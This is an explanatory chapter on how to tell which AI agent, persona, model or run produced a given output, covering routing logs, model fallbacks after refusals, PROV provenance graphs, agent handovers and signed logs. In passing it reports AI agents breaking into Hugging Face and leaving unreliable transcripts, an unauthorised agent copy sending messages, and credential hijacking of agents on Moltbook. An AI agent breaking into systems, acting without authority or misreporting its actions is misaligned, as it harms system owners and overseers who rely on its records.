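The word "I" in a text doesn't always refer to the writer, since a novelist can also write "I" as a character. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tests where first-person statements come from in a base model, which is a network that developers haven't yet trained to act as an assistant. Its samples from the base model OLMo included 765 passages in which an AI described itself in the first person, and 74% of them came from prompts that asked the model to continue a story about a chatbot. Training a model as an assistant makes first-person statements far more common, but readers still can't tell from the word alone whether Marlow, Claude or a character in a quoted story is speaking.

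If the agent is still running, Dana can ask it, but the wording matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports answers from the model Llama 3.3 70B after prompts that assigned it a job. Asked "Who are you?", it said it was a researcher and described the work. Asked whether it was a large language model, it said yes, but that it was also an engineer. Each question drew out a different identity, so a checker who asked only one would get an incomplete answer. "Who am I talking to right now?" is a better question because it doesn't suggest a reply.

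An agent asked a general question about itself may also leave out facts it has available. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave agents invented identities, each with a name, a "parent" identity it descended from, a mission, values and a way of addressing its human collaborator. They combined 16 such identities with three versions of GPT-5.6 and put 32 test prompts to each of the 48 combinations, for 1,536 responses. All 48 agents named the parent when asked for it directly, but only 1 did when asked for four sentences on who it was and where it came from. Only 14 gave their full assigned name, while 39 gave the label of the software they ran in.

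Two small follow-ups, each with eight identities on one model, help explain this. When the request named the wanted facts, the number of self-descriptions that included the agent's name, parent and form of address rose from zero to seven. When the software's label in the start-up text was changed, the number that included the agent's own name rose from one to seven, though the parent was still missing. So if Marlow leaves a fact out when describing itself, it may still have that fact, and Dana should ask for it specifically without supplying the answer.

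Asking the agent who it is may not identify the persona that wrote the report, because the question comes on a new turn and the persona prompt may have been removed or restored since then. A developer who kept the original request can rebuild it with the question added at the end and see which persona answers. This is still a reconstruction, but it tests the state that produced the output.

### One persona, several wearers

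Even if every check succeeds, and the prompt was there, "I" meant Marlow and the voice was right, Dana may not know which agent wrote to her, because a firm can give the same persona to any number of agents.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, build this into the design of an agent system. A persona is a role that zero, one or many agents may "wear" at once. It consists of three text files holding working instructions, a personality and long-term memories. The system stores them with Git, which tracks versions of files. An agent that takes on the persona gets its own copy, or fork, of the files, and their text goes at the top of its system prompt. The agent can edit its copy without affecting the others, and it can pull in a newer version of the original. A person can also publish one agent's improvements back to the shared files.

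If Dana's firm worked this way, the engineering and sales departments could each have a Marlow, and after a month the two might have different instructions and memories. The persona criterion would then return both for a message signed "Marlow", or whichever matches if the criterion specifies a version. The engineering agent could also drop Marlow and take on another persona while keeping its work and session log, so different names on two reports don't prove that different agents wrote them.

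The first entry in an agent's L3M log is the system prompt assembled when the agent starts, so a checker can compare the wording that each Marlow received. The log doesn't include the short note that each request carries for the model that will answer it. If the request falls back to another model, that model's note replaces the first one. Someone reconstructing the exact request would need those notes as well.

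### Histories behind the same profile

An agent's past might distinguish it from others with the same persona. He and Yu (2026), in *The Situated Identity Test*, imagine two agents called Mara. Both are 30-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same education, hobbies and personality. One spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia. The other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. An interviewer asks Mara where she found the best matcha near the Kamo River when she lived in Japan. A model that has read only the shared profile could describe a tea shop, an answer that would fit only the second Mara.

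He and Yu prove a limit on how well such a model can do. Let *m* histories share one profile, and let *Vᵢ* be the set of replies that are valid for history *i*. The model sees the same question and the same profile in every case, so each reply has the same probability whichever history is the right one. If no reply is valid for two histories at once, the probabilities of a valid reply can't add up to more than 1:

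Pr(*V*₁) + Pr(*V*₂) + … + Pr(*Vₘ*) ≤ 1

The average chance of a valid reply is therefore at most 1/*m*, or 50% for the two Maras. For the same reason, if both Maras are equally likely to produce a text, the text gives a reader no evidence about which of them wrote it, however distinctive its voice.

The proof covers only agents with no other clue to their history. He and Yu also ran a pilot in which some agents had such a clue. It used two pairs of histories, 22 questions and two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Ten of the questions had answers that were valid for only one history in a pair. With the profile alone, neither model ever gave the answer that fitted its assigned history. Their score of 0% was below the 50% ceiling because nearly all the replies fitted neither history, a group that includes "I don't know". When the models also had the history, as a full record, retrieved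 extracts or a structured summary, they gave the right answer between 87.5% and 100% of the time.

The pilot is too small to support strong conclusions about either model. Its scoring program matches patterns in the text, and nobody has yet checked it against human readers. An earlier version mistook denials for memories. The full benchmark, with 25 pairs and 10,000 questions, is still a plan. Even with a larger sample, a correct memory would show only that the history reached the model. The successful agents could read the history, and any other agent with access to the same notes could presumably answer just as well. Showing that only one agent could have used the history requires a record of who had access to it.

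Decisions, like memories, can carry traces of an identity. Zhao and Zhao paired their 16 identities and gave both members of each pair the same dilemmas, written so that their different values or habits required opposite choices. A model passed a dilemma only if it chose correctly for both identities. On the first four pairs, the three versions of GPT-5.6 passed 79%, 36% and 93% of the time, and the results for the other four pairs were almost the same. A decision was therefore good evidence of which identity was installed in one model but usually no help in another.

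Those figures come from a simple check of whether the reply made the required choice. Zhao and Zhao also had AI judges grade the whole reply. The strongest model's score fell from 93% to 68% when both replies had to get full marks from GPT-6 Astra, and to 11% when they had to get full marks from Claude Opus 5. If a checker asks an AI whether a reply "sounds like Marlow", the answer will probably depend on which AI they ask. The study also took only one response per test prompt from each combination, tested only one company's models, and used no human graders.

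### Matching a voice to a record

Investigators who can't question an agent or test its memory can still examine the style and content of a text. Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026), in *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, tried using these to match messages to personas built from posts on Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents hold the accounts. They sorted 41,300 posts into five clusters by meaning and had GPT-4o write a persona for each. Five simulated speakers then discussed whether agents should act without permission, and a program compared each of their 44 messages with the five personas. It picked the right persona for 33 messages, or 75%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

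| Persona | Messages matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Self-Modder, who tunes and repairs systems | 8 of 8 |
| Degen Trader, who chases quick profits | 8 of 9 |
| Chaos Agent, who tests rules by breaking them | 7 of 9 |
| Loyal Companion, who holds the group together | 7 of 9 |
| Existentialist, who asks what it all means | 3 of 9 |

The Self-Modder's technical vocabulary made it easy to recognise. The Existentialist's messages were mostly misattributed to the Chaos Agent and the Loyal Companion, and on average a wrong persona scored higher than the right one. Overall accuracy is therefore a misleading guide to whether a particular message came from the Existentialist.

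This was also an easier task than attributing a real post. Each speaker was acting out one of the profiles that the program later used for matching, and each profile summarised a cluster of posts, which could come from many agents. The program also had to choose one of the five. It turned the similarity *sₖ* between a message and profile *k* into a probability with the formula

*pₖ* = exp(*sₖ* / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ* / 0.1)

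The probabilities depend only on the differences between the similarity scores. A profile that scores 0.07 higher than another gets about twice its probability, whether the two scores are 0.80 and 0.73 or 0.10 and 0.03. In the second case the message resembles neither profile, so somebody else probably wrote it. Anyone who uses this method on real outputs should look at the raw similarity as well as the probability. They should also include the model's default assistant voice among the candidates, because the Paul experiments suggest that an agent returns to this voice when it loses its persona.

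Suppose Dana finds a second warning signed "Marlow", and the firm has one Marlow in engineering and another in sales. If the persona prompt was present and the voice fits, she can say that the warning was written as Marlow and tell a colleague which name to ask for, but she can't yet say which Marlow sent it. If the text mentions a repair recorded only in the engineering agent's notes, the engineering agent probably sent it, unless the sales agent could read those notes too. If the text refers to Marlow as "he", describes a memory that the agent's record rules out, or scores almost as well against the default assistant as against Marlow, she should suspect a false match and go back to the request the model received.

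## Attributing by who was given the task and whose account sent the result

If Dana can't tell from the voice which Marlow wrote to her, the firm may still have a record of where her request went and which account sent the answer. The routing criterion relies on that record. Inbound routing attributes an output to the agent that received the task, and outbound routing attributes it to the agent whose account or channel delivered the result.

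The agent given the task and the agent whose account sent the result can be different. Suppose Dana sends a request directly to security-writer, which the firm doesn't allow to send email. Security-writer saves its report in a shared folder, and a script emails it to Dana from the address of another agent, Marlow. Attributing the report by inbound routing, or who was given the task, identifies security-writer, while outbound routing, or whose account sent the result, identifies Marlow, even though Marlow never ran. If Dana replies with a correction, it will go to Marlow, which has never had the report in its context.

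Inbound routing also needs a rule for delegated tasks. In the original case, both Marlow and security-writer received an assignment. The first assignment shows which agent took on Dana's request, and the last shows which agent had to produce the draft. A proposed addition to OpenTelemetry's logging format would help by recording whether an agent was started by another agent or by a user, program or schedule.

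Outbound routing has a similar problem when agents share an account. If every agent at the firm posts through one address, the criterion attributes each post to all of them, so the firm needs a separate record of which agent used the address each time.

### How a router picks an agent

Pirmoradi, Momeni and colleagues (2026), in *Scriptorium*, describe a library search tool in which a group of researchers shares a chat with seven AI agents. Each agent has a name and one job. ARIA summarises documents, for example, CLIO formats citations, and SOCRATES looks for gaps in the evidence. A manager, which is also a language model with its own prompt, distributes the requests:

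1. If the user's message names an agent after an @ sign, the software sends the request directly to that agent and skips the manager.
2. Otherwise the manager reads the message and returns its choice of agent with a confidence score, such as 0.9. It receives only the message, without the group's documents or earlier chat.
3. If the score is below 0.7, the manager lists the active agents and asks the user to clarify.
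4. If the call to the manager fails, a simpler program chooses an agent by keywords.

Attribution also requires checking whether the agent's model ran. For example, if a user asks ARIA for a summary without attaching a document, the software returns a fixed message explaining what ARIA needs, without running ARIA's model. Inbound routing attributes that reply to ARIA, but a programmer wrote it in advance.

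Scriptorium saves each chat message with its text, a username and a key for the agent. The main fields that Pirmoradi and colleagues list don't include the path a request took or the manager's confidence. Someone checking the record later could find an @ sign in the user's message, but couldn't tell whether the manager chose the agent or a keyword matched. Asking the manager again wouldn't settle it, because a language model can answer the same question differently. The router may also have changed since. An earlier version of Scriptorium kept a second copy of the routing code in the browser, and at one point that copy lacked two of the seven agents.

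A firm that wants to reconstruct its assignments should therefore log more at the time:

| Path | What to log |
|---|---|
| The user names an agent | The message, the name the software found in it, and the agent that received the task |
| The manager chooses | The message, the agents available, the choice, the confidence score, and the versions of the manager's model and prompt |
| The manager asks for clarification | The first message, the question, the user's answer, and the agent that finally received the task |
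| Keywords decide | The error that stopped the manager, the words that matched, and the version of the rules |
| A check stops the request | The chosen agent, the missing input, and the fact that no model ran for that agent |

The confidence score explains why the software delegated a request, but it's weak evidence that the choice was right. The manager's model generates the score itself, and nothing yet shows that choices scored at 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If the manager sends SOCRATES a request that should have gone to another agent, inbound routing still attributes the output to SOCRATES, because it was assigned the task. A developer who wants to prevent a repeat should look at the manager.

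### Several models behind one agent

All seven Scriptorium agents use the same model, so knowing which agent answered doesn't help identify which weights produced the answer. The software requests the model as "gpt-5", an alias that OpenAI can point at a newer version without any change in Scriptorium. In Dana's case, one agent's request involved two models, because the firm sent it to Opus 5 and a fallback brought in Opus 4.8.

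Fallbacks are easy to miss in a log. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a refusal arrives with the status code 200, which web software uses for success, so a monitor that only counts errors won't register it. The developer has to check for the value "refusal" in the field that gives the reason the model stopped. Another field names the policy area, which helps explain why the switch happened. Many routers don't record that.

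The log's contents also depend on who makes the second attempt. With server-side fallback, Anthropic returns one response that covers both attempts. A developer can instead receive the refusal and send a new request to another model. The log then has two separate calls and may have nothing that connects them. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a token that could connect them, though its purpose is billing. The refusal includes the token, and the developer attaches it to the retry to avoid paying again for text the service has already stored. The token expires after five minutes, works once, and requires the second request to match the first. A firm that keeps the token with both calls can later show that they belong together.

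Anthropic's own apps switch models by default when a request is blocked. According to Anthropic's help pages, a blocked request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 currently goes to Opus 5 if it concerns biology or chemistry, and to Opus 4.8 if it concerns techniques for cyberattacks. One conversation could therefore contain answers from three models, all under the name Claude. After a switch from Opus 5, the app keeps the less capable model selected until the user changes it back, so later answers come from that model even if no further request is blocked.

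These rules change quickly. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes a version of server-side fallback that could only switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, while newer documentation covers more models. Anyone tracing an old response needs the rules that applied on that date. They also need the firm's own log, because the response identifies the model that answered but not whether Marlow or security-writer made the request. If the metadata are missing, they would have to identify the model from its text, which is harder.

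### Which log fields identify the agent and the model

The OpenTelemetry fields that bear on routing each need some care:

| To find out | Field | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent ran | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name` and `gen_ai.agent.version` | The application supplies the name, so two agents may have the same one |
| Which conversation it belonged to | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Several agents can work in one conversation |
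| Which model the software requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | This may be an alias, and another model may have answered |
| Which model answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | The record of the individual model call is the place to look |
| Which provider served the model | `gen_ai.provider.name` | It may be wrong if one service passes requests to another company's model |

The field for the answering model can also show which specific version an alias referred to. In OpenTelemetry's example, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the answering model is "gpt-4-0613".

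The record of an agent's invocation still has a field for the requested model, but a later version of the convention dropped the field for the model that answered. An essay by TinyFish is therefore only partly right when it complains that the fields describing an agent leave out its model, so a checker has to search individual model calls to find out which model did the reasoning. A single field could be misleading anyway, because one invocation can include dozens of calls answered by different models.

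OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends titling the record of an individual call with the operation and the *requested* model. The call that drafted Dana's report would therefore appear in a list as something like "chat claude-opus-5", although Opus 4.8 answered it. A developer would have to open the record to find out which model answered.

TinyFish also points out that traces don't record why a router chose a particular model. OpenTelemetry's list has no field for that reason or for the account that delivered the result. If Marlow sends an email by calling a tool, the tool's logged inputs may include the address. If a script sends the email after the agent has stopped, as with the shared folder, the firm has to log the delivery separately.

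### When other people can use the account

Outbound routing assumes that nobody else can send from an agent's account. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, that assumption failed within days of the site's launch in January 2026. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding a database key in the code that the website sent to every visitor. Moltbook hadn't restricted what the key could do, so the key gave access to the whole database, including every registered agent's secret credentials. Anyone who copied an agent's credentials could post and send messages as that agent.

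The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same flaw independently. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent on the Site* made it public, and Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that 404 Media confirmed for itself that the credentials were accessible.

Wiz's researchers could also rewrite posts already on the site, and changed one to prove it. So a post might have come from the right agent and still contain somebody else's words. Moltbook protected the credentials less than two hours after Wiz first made contact, but people could still edit posts for another hour and a quarter.

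People could pose as agents on Moltbook without a stolen credential. The site had no way to check that an AI had produced a post, so a person could write one and submit it as an agent with a simple web request. It also set no limit on how fast someone could register agents. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each.

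### Who decided what the agent would post

Even when an agent uses its own account, a human may have told it what to write. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) call this the agent attribution problem. They collected 370,737 Moltbook posts by 46,872 agents in 4,257 communities, about half of everything posted in the site's first 12 days. They argue that nobody can tell from such data whether an agent wrote a particular post on its own initiative or on a human's instructions.

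An outside observer sees only a post's text, time, community, votes and replies, not the agent's instructions, and so can't tell whether the agent acted autonomously or a human directed it. For any autonomous post, the operator could have privately told the agent to write about that topic, in that community's style, at around that time, and the result could have been the same. Real instructions range from "be helpful" to exact dictation, but an observer who can't tell the extremes apart can't make finer distinctions either.

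Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception. If an agent responds to a news event faster than a person could write and send instructions, it probably acted on its own. A slow response doesn't show whether the agent acted on its own, because agents can be slow too.

They present the claim as a conjecture, and the argument for it rules out certainty more clearly than it rules out probability. By Bayes' rule,

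P(*z* = 1 | *X*) / P(*z* = 0 | *X*) = [P(*X* | *z* = 1) / P(*X* | *z* = 0)] × [P(*z* = 1) / P(*z* = 0)]

The argument shows only that a directed agent could produce any given post, not that directed and autonomous agents produce it equally often. If operators often order advertisements for a cryptocurrency and undirected agents rarely write them, such an advertisement is evidence of direction. Estimating how strong that evidence is would require a sample of posts of known origin, which the Moltbook data don't include. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that a platform could partly solve the problem by disclosing system prompts.

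The definition of *z* assumes that an AI agent wrote every post, but Wiz's findings mean that some posts may have come from people with no model involved. The dataset begins at the launch on 28 January, so it includes the days when the database was open.

### What posting times reveal about an account

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, thinks attribution is easier than this and infers human influence from the timing of an account's posts. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, whose heartbeats wake an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while prompts from a person at odd times make its posts less regular. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts,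 Li counts the 15.3% with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a value above 1.0 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were in between.

The main support for this reading comes from an outage of about 44 hours that followed Moltbook's security breach, after which every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people were actively running the irregular accounts. That seems plausible, but the result shows only that those owners were paying attention, not that they dictated any particular post. Li also found no significant association between irregular timing and two other possible signs of human involvement (promotional or task-like content and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account). Li takes this to mean that the signals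 measure different things, but it also means that they don't confirm the timing method.

The measure is also sensitive to interruptions. If an agent posts every four hours but one of its ten gaps lasts 44 hours, the mean gap is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12. The resulting coefficient of 1.5 is well inside the human-influenced range, even though the agent is otherwise perfectly regular. Removing known outages first avoids this error.

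Li's result doesn't contradict the conjecture, because Li classified accounts and the conjecture is about single posts. An operator can put dictated text into an agent's next scheduled post, and the post's timing will look autonomous. An agent that reacts to events can also post irregularly with no human involved.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also scored accounts on five signals, including a verified email address, a proven link to an owner, and karma, the site's reputation score. The top 40% of accounts received 2.71 upvotes on average, and the bottom 40% received 1.73. The scoring method probably produces part of that gap, because karma on sites like this comes largely from upvotes. A well-established account can still belong to an operator who dictates every post.

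### What Dana can conclude from a routing record

Before Dana relies on the account that sent the second warning signed "Marlow", she should find out who had its credentials at the time and whether anyone could have changed the message after it went out. Suppose only the engineering Marlow could use the account, and the log shows that it received a request at 9:02 and sent the warning at 9:40. Dana then knows that the engineering Marlow both got the task and delivered the result, so she knows where to send her questions.

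She still doesn't know who composed the warning. The two log entries would be the same whether Marlow wrote every word, copied Priya's old audit or passed on a draft from security-writer. To find out, she needs a record of what Marlow's run did in the 38 minutes between the entries.

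## Attributing by the run that produced the output

Process lineage fills the 38-minute gap in Dana's log by working backwards from the text to the run that produced it, and from there to whatever started the run and whatever the run read. If the harness logged each step, the procedure is short:

1. Save the exact file or message that Dana received and compute its hash. An edited copy is a different artefact with a different history.
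2. Find the write event, which is the log entry for the creation of that artefact.
3. Note the run in which the write event occurred.
4. Find what started that run. If another run did, look up what started that one, and continue until the chain reaches a person, a schedule or an outside program.
5. List everything the run read before it wrote, and trace each item that may have supplied content in the same way.

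Bernstein, a tool for running coding agents, automates much of this. According to Bernstein's *Artifact lineage trail*, a developer can give it a file, or one line of a file, and get back the run, prompt and inputs behind it, followed by the producers of those inputs. Each record holds the file's hash, the range of lines, the identifiers of the agent and run, the model, the time and a hash of the prompt. A checker can use the prompt hash to confirm that a saved prompt is the right one, but can't recover a lost prompt from it. Bernstein makes a record when an agent edits a file through a patching tool, so changes made another way may not be recorded. The trail covers only one run, so someone has to join the records of separate runs by hand.

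### The PROV relations and a complete graph

The World Wide Web Consortium, the standards body for the web, published a general vocabulary for such histories called *PROV-DM* (2013). *PROV-DM* describes them in terms of entities (such as files), activities (such as runs) and agents. An agent here is anything that bears some responsibility, so the term covers people and companies as well as software.

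| Relation | What it means |
|---|---|
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity produced the entity |
| `used` | An activity began to make use of the entity |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | An earlier entity went into the making of this one |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent had a role in the activity |
| `wasAttributedTo` | An agent bears some responsibility for the entity's existence |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | An agent did the work for another, which keeps some responsibility |

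Suppose the log shows that Marlow wrote a short brief and used it to start security-writer. Security-writer copied a paragraph from Priya's audit into a draft, and Marlow added an introduction and sent the warning. The full graph is:

```
entity(request)
entity(brief)
entity(audit)
entity(draft)
entity(warning)

activity(marlow-run)
activity(writer-run)

agent(dana, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
agent(priya, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
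agent(marlow, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(security-writer, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])

used(marlow-run, request)
wasGeneratedBy(brief, marlow-run)
wasStartedBy(writer-run, brief, marlow-run, -)
used(writer-run, brief)
used(writer-run, audit)
wasGeneratedBy(draft, writer-run)
used(marlow-run, draft)
wasGeneratedBy(warning, marlow-run)

wasDerivedFrom(draft, audit, [ prov:type='prov:Quotation' ])
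wasDerivedFrom(warning, draft, [ prov:type='prov:Revision' ])

wasAssociatedWith(marlow-run, marlow)
wasAssociatedWith(writer-run, security-writer)
actedOnBehalfOf(security-writer, marlow, writer-run)
actedOnBehalfOf(marlow, dana, marlow-run)

wasAttributedTo(request, dana)
wasAttributedTo(audit, priya)
wasAttributedTo(draft, security-writer)
wasAttributedTo(warning, marlow)
```

The `wasStartedBy` line links security-writer's run to Marlow's run, which produced the brief that started it. The dash stands for a missing time. Dana can trace `warning` back through Marlow's run to the draft, through security-writer's run to the audit, and from the audit to Priya.

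Several of these lines establish less than they seem to. `used(writer-run, audit)` means only that the run opened the audit. W3C compares this to a painter who mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas. It counts one thing as derived from another only if the first had some influence on the second, but it doesn't specify how to establish that influence. The quotation line shows that the draft repeats some of the audit, but not which part. `wasAttributedTo(warning, marlow)` means that some activity of Marlow's produced the warning, but doesn't identify the activity. W3C's example attributes a copied paragraph to the person who copied it, so "attributed to" doesn't necessarily mean "worded by".

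The delegation lines don't show how much responsibility each party bears, either. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university, and all of them bear some responsibility.

PROV is older than language-model agents. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it with types for an AI agent, a tool execution and a single model call. The graph records the prompt and model used in each call and attributes the response to the agent. If a fallback had switched models halfway through the draft, the graph could show two models but only one agent.

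They applied the extension to metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent running on GPT-4o chooses the control settings for each layer. Earlier decisions inform later ones, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice may affect many of the layers that follow. With the graph, an engineer can trace a faulty layer back to the prompt and sensor readings behind an earlier decision. The live connection to the sensors was still under development, and the preliminary evaluation shows that such queries are possible, but not that the records would be complete in daily use.

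*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates use from dependence. A step may read ten documents and depend on only one. To find out which, an investigator has to remove or change a document and rerun the step. A log can show that security-writer produced a draft, but it can't show that the warning would have been different without that draft. Because model output is partly random, one rerun isn't enough, and the investigator would need several runs with the audit and several without.

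### Nearest run or root run

Once Dana has the graph, she still has to decide which run to name. The nearest run is the one that generated the output. The root run is the one where the chain of starts ends. If *g*(*o*) is the run that generated output *o*, and *p*(*r*) is the run that started run *r*, the chain is

*g*(*o*), *p*(*g*(*o*)), *p*(*p*(*g*(*o*))), …

and the root run is its last member. For the draft, the nearest run is security-writer's and the root run is Marlow's. For the warning, Marlow's run is both, because Marlow edited the draft and so generated a new artefact.

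If Marlow had sent the draft on unchanged, the answer would depend on whether forwarding creates a new output. PROV permits either description. W3C suggests that a car in Boston and the same car after being driven to Cambridge may be two entities. For attribution, it is better to compare hashes and, if they match, attribute the output to the run that first generated the content. Otherwise a parent would count as the producer of every report it forwarded.

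User interfaces also need to track which run produced each output. AG-UI is a protocol for sending an agent's activity to a user's screen. Its draft *Subagents* specification gives each invocation of a subagent its own identifier, so if Marlow calls security-writer twice in one run, the two calls get different identifiers. An event that opens without an identifier belongs to the parent, so if a harness fails to tag security-writer's messages, they will all appear to be Marlow's.

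When a parent agent returns a subagent's result as its own, a developer fixing a problem in the result should start with the nearest run, because it contains the searches and instructions behind the text. If that run's inputs were already wrong, the developer should move up the chain, since the parent decided to delegate, wrote the brief and accepted the result. Dana has never dealt with security-writer, so she can take her questions to the root.

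A fork copies one run's context into two runs that then continue separately. Suppose Marlow's run forks at 9:10, and one branch writes a warning for engineers while the other writes one for managers. Recording the nearest run for each warning distinguishes the two, which matters if only one contains a mistake. Recording the root run matters if both contain the same mistake, because it probably entered before the fork. Knowing that the warnings share a root run also keeps Dana from treating them as independent findings. Some software may let one branch keep the old run number, which makes it look like the original, but both branches continue the same context equally.

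When a run merges the outputs of several others, the merging run is the nearest run, and it is the right one to examine if the merged report contradicts itself or leaves out a finding. To attribute the findings themselves, an investigator has to trace each input back to its source. If Dana started one of the original runs and Priya the other, the report has two root runs, and attribution by root run should return both, ideally with a note of which passages came from which. If a script pasted two drafts together, no agent took part in the merge, so the nearest agent runs are the two that wrote the drafts.

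A resumed session can spread one piece of work over two runs. For example, Marlow might pause overnight until Priya approves a test. AG-UI's draft lets a suspended invocation continue under the same identifier in a later run, so a search for that identifier may return events from both days. The nearest run finished the work, and it is worth checking closely because the model or instructions may have changed overnight, or the persona prompt may have gone missing, as Paul's did. The root run contains the original request and perhaps most of the research, so it is the better answer for someone who wants to know which assignment led to the output.

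A handover passes unfinished work to a successor. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved a small task from a laptop to a desktop computer. On the laptop, an agent put four records into a standard form, saved them and paused. On the desktop, the software checked the hash of the saved file and the agent computed the totals. The nearest run for the totals was on the desktop, but if the agent had misread a record on the laptop, only the earlier run would show it. The task kept the same identifier throughout, so a checker can connect the two runs. The nearest run also has a practical advantage, because the successor can still answer questions, while the predecessor may no longer exist.

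### Copied memory and authority

A handover raises a further question, which is what entitles the successor to continue as the same agent. Zhao and Zhao describe the part of an agent that persists over time as

*P* = (*I*, *M*, *B*)

where *I* is the agent's identity record, *M* is its private memory and unfinished work, and *B* is its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness, the server and the chat account can all change around it. They mean this as a description of a system and make no claim about consciousness or personhood.

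Copying the agent's folder to a second server duplicates *I*, *M* and *B* completely, including any serial number that was supposed to be unique. Both copies will give the same name and recall the same events. So Zhao and Zhao argue that a copy doesn't gain the original's authority by having its memory. A successor also needs a traceable history and permission to continue, and only one copy at a time can have permission to act as the sole continuation.

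Their protocol grants this permission at a single promotion point. First the old copy stops taking work, and the software fences it, so it must refuse to act from then on. The software then saves a checkpoint, validates it, connects the new copy to its model and accounts, and loads the memory. After a final check, the new copy receives a higher authority number and starts work. If the handover fails before promotion, an operator can return control to the old copy, but only after confirming that the new one isn't active.

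Memory can't determine which of two identical copies' replies counts as Marlow's. Suppose the firm copies the engineering Marlow from server A to server B, and the current authority number is 7. The software fences A, and B becomes active with number 8. Each copy then drafts a reply to Dana. B's reply goes out as Marlow's. A has to refuse to send its own, and a delayed action that still carries number 7 fails the check. If the firm had promoted A and fenced B, A's reply would have gone out, although the memories would have been exactly the same. If the firm wants both copies to keep working, it can declare them replicas, but then "Marlow sent it" no longer identifies one copy, and the firm needs a rule for who is responsible for what.

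Authority doesn't settle the whole attribution, though. If A sends its reply without authority, A's run still produced it, and process lineage must identify that run, even though A had no right to make a commitment in Marlow's name. An investigator who left A out because it was unauthorised would miss the most important event in the case. Permission also isn't enough for continuity. Even if it were authorised, promoting a month-old copy and discarding everything Marlow had learned since would break Zhao and Zhao's rule that a handover must not silently reset memory.

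The evidence for the protocol comes from small, supervised tests. In the main series, 14 installations handed over their work, and none of them would run afterwards. In one case, Zhao and Zhao killed a worker before it replied and let another finish the task, and the software then rejected a reply carrying the first worker's code. The tasks were simple arithmetic. Zhao and Zhao didn't test a detached copy that still had working passwords, and they acknowledge that their software couldn't control one, because a service such as Slack doesn't check the authority number. The firm would have to revoke the copy's credentials or get the service to check the number. The protocol also depends on the people who approve each promotion being trustworthy.

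### What a signed log establishes

A signature on a log shows that someone with the key signed those records and that nobody has changed them since. Whose key it was determines what else it shows. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish model, agent, workload and delegated identity, and a log signed by the process that ran security-writer would establish only one of these directly:

| Identity | In Dana's case | Does the signed log establish it? |
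|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights that generated the draft | No, the process only reports a model's name |
| Agent | Security-writer's instructions and tools | No, unless a trusted party tied the key to that configuration |
| Workload | The process that was running when the log entry was made | Yes, if no other process could use the key |
| Delegated | Dana's permission for Marlow to act for her | Only if the log includes a signed grant that a checker can verify |

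Workload identity can be fairly strong. SPIRE, a program that issues short-lived certificates to processes, checks properties such as the process's user account and the fingerprint of its software image before issuing one, so a different program on the same machine can't get security-writer's certificate just by requesting it. But one server process may handle many runs, so the log still needs a run identifier, and the signature doesn't prove that the process recorded the correct identifier.

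Often the key isn't tied to a single process. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys. If Marlow and security-writer share a key, the key doesn't show which of them used it. Bernstein signs its records with an HMAC, a code that depends on a secret key. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also produce one, so it protects the records from outsiders but doesn't prove which of the key's holders made them. Bernstein offers an additional signature made with a customer's own key.

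Delegated identity gets harder to establish as the chain grows. With one delegation, an access token can name the user and the agent in separate fields, so a service can see that Marlow is acting for Dana. If Marlow delegates to security-writer and security-writer to a fourth party, Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed protocol that can prove which person authorised the final action. When the agents belong to different companies, no standard ensures that the companies' logs can be matched. The `actedOnBehalfOf` lines in a graph may then record only what each party claims.

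### Incomplete and false records

The main weakness of process lineage is that it depends entirely on its records. If the log omits a run, that run's output looks as if an earlier or later run produced it. If the log is false, the attribution will look certain but be wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators found some of the agents' transcripts unreliable. Lineage therefore needs records that the agents can't write, kept in storage they can't change. The harness should log when runs start and stop, the file store should log its own writes, and the mail server should log what it sends.

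Wang and colleagues sort the links in a graph by where they come from. The runtime emits an instrumented link, such as the record that a run read a file. A person or a model judges an inferred link afterwards, such as the claim that one step depended on another. The agent itself reports a declared link, such as a citation, and this is the weakest kind. An agent's account of its own reasoning is also only a declaration, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. If a graph draws all three kinds with the same arrow, readers can't tell them apart. In PROV, a firm can keep what the harness logged separate from what Marlow reported by putting them in different bundles, which are named sets of statements whose own origin can be recorded.

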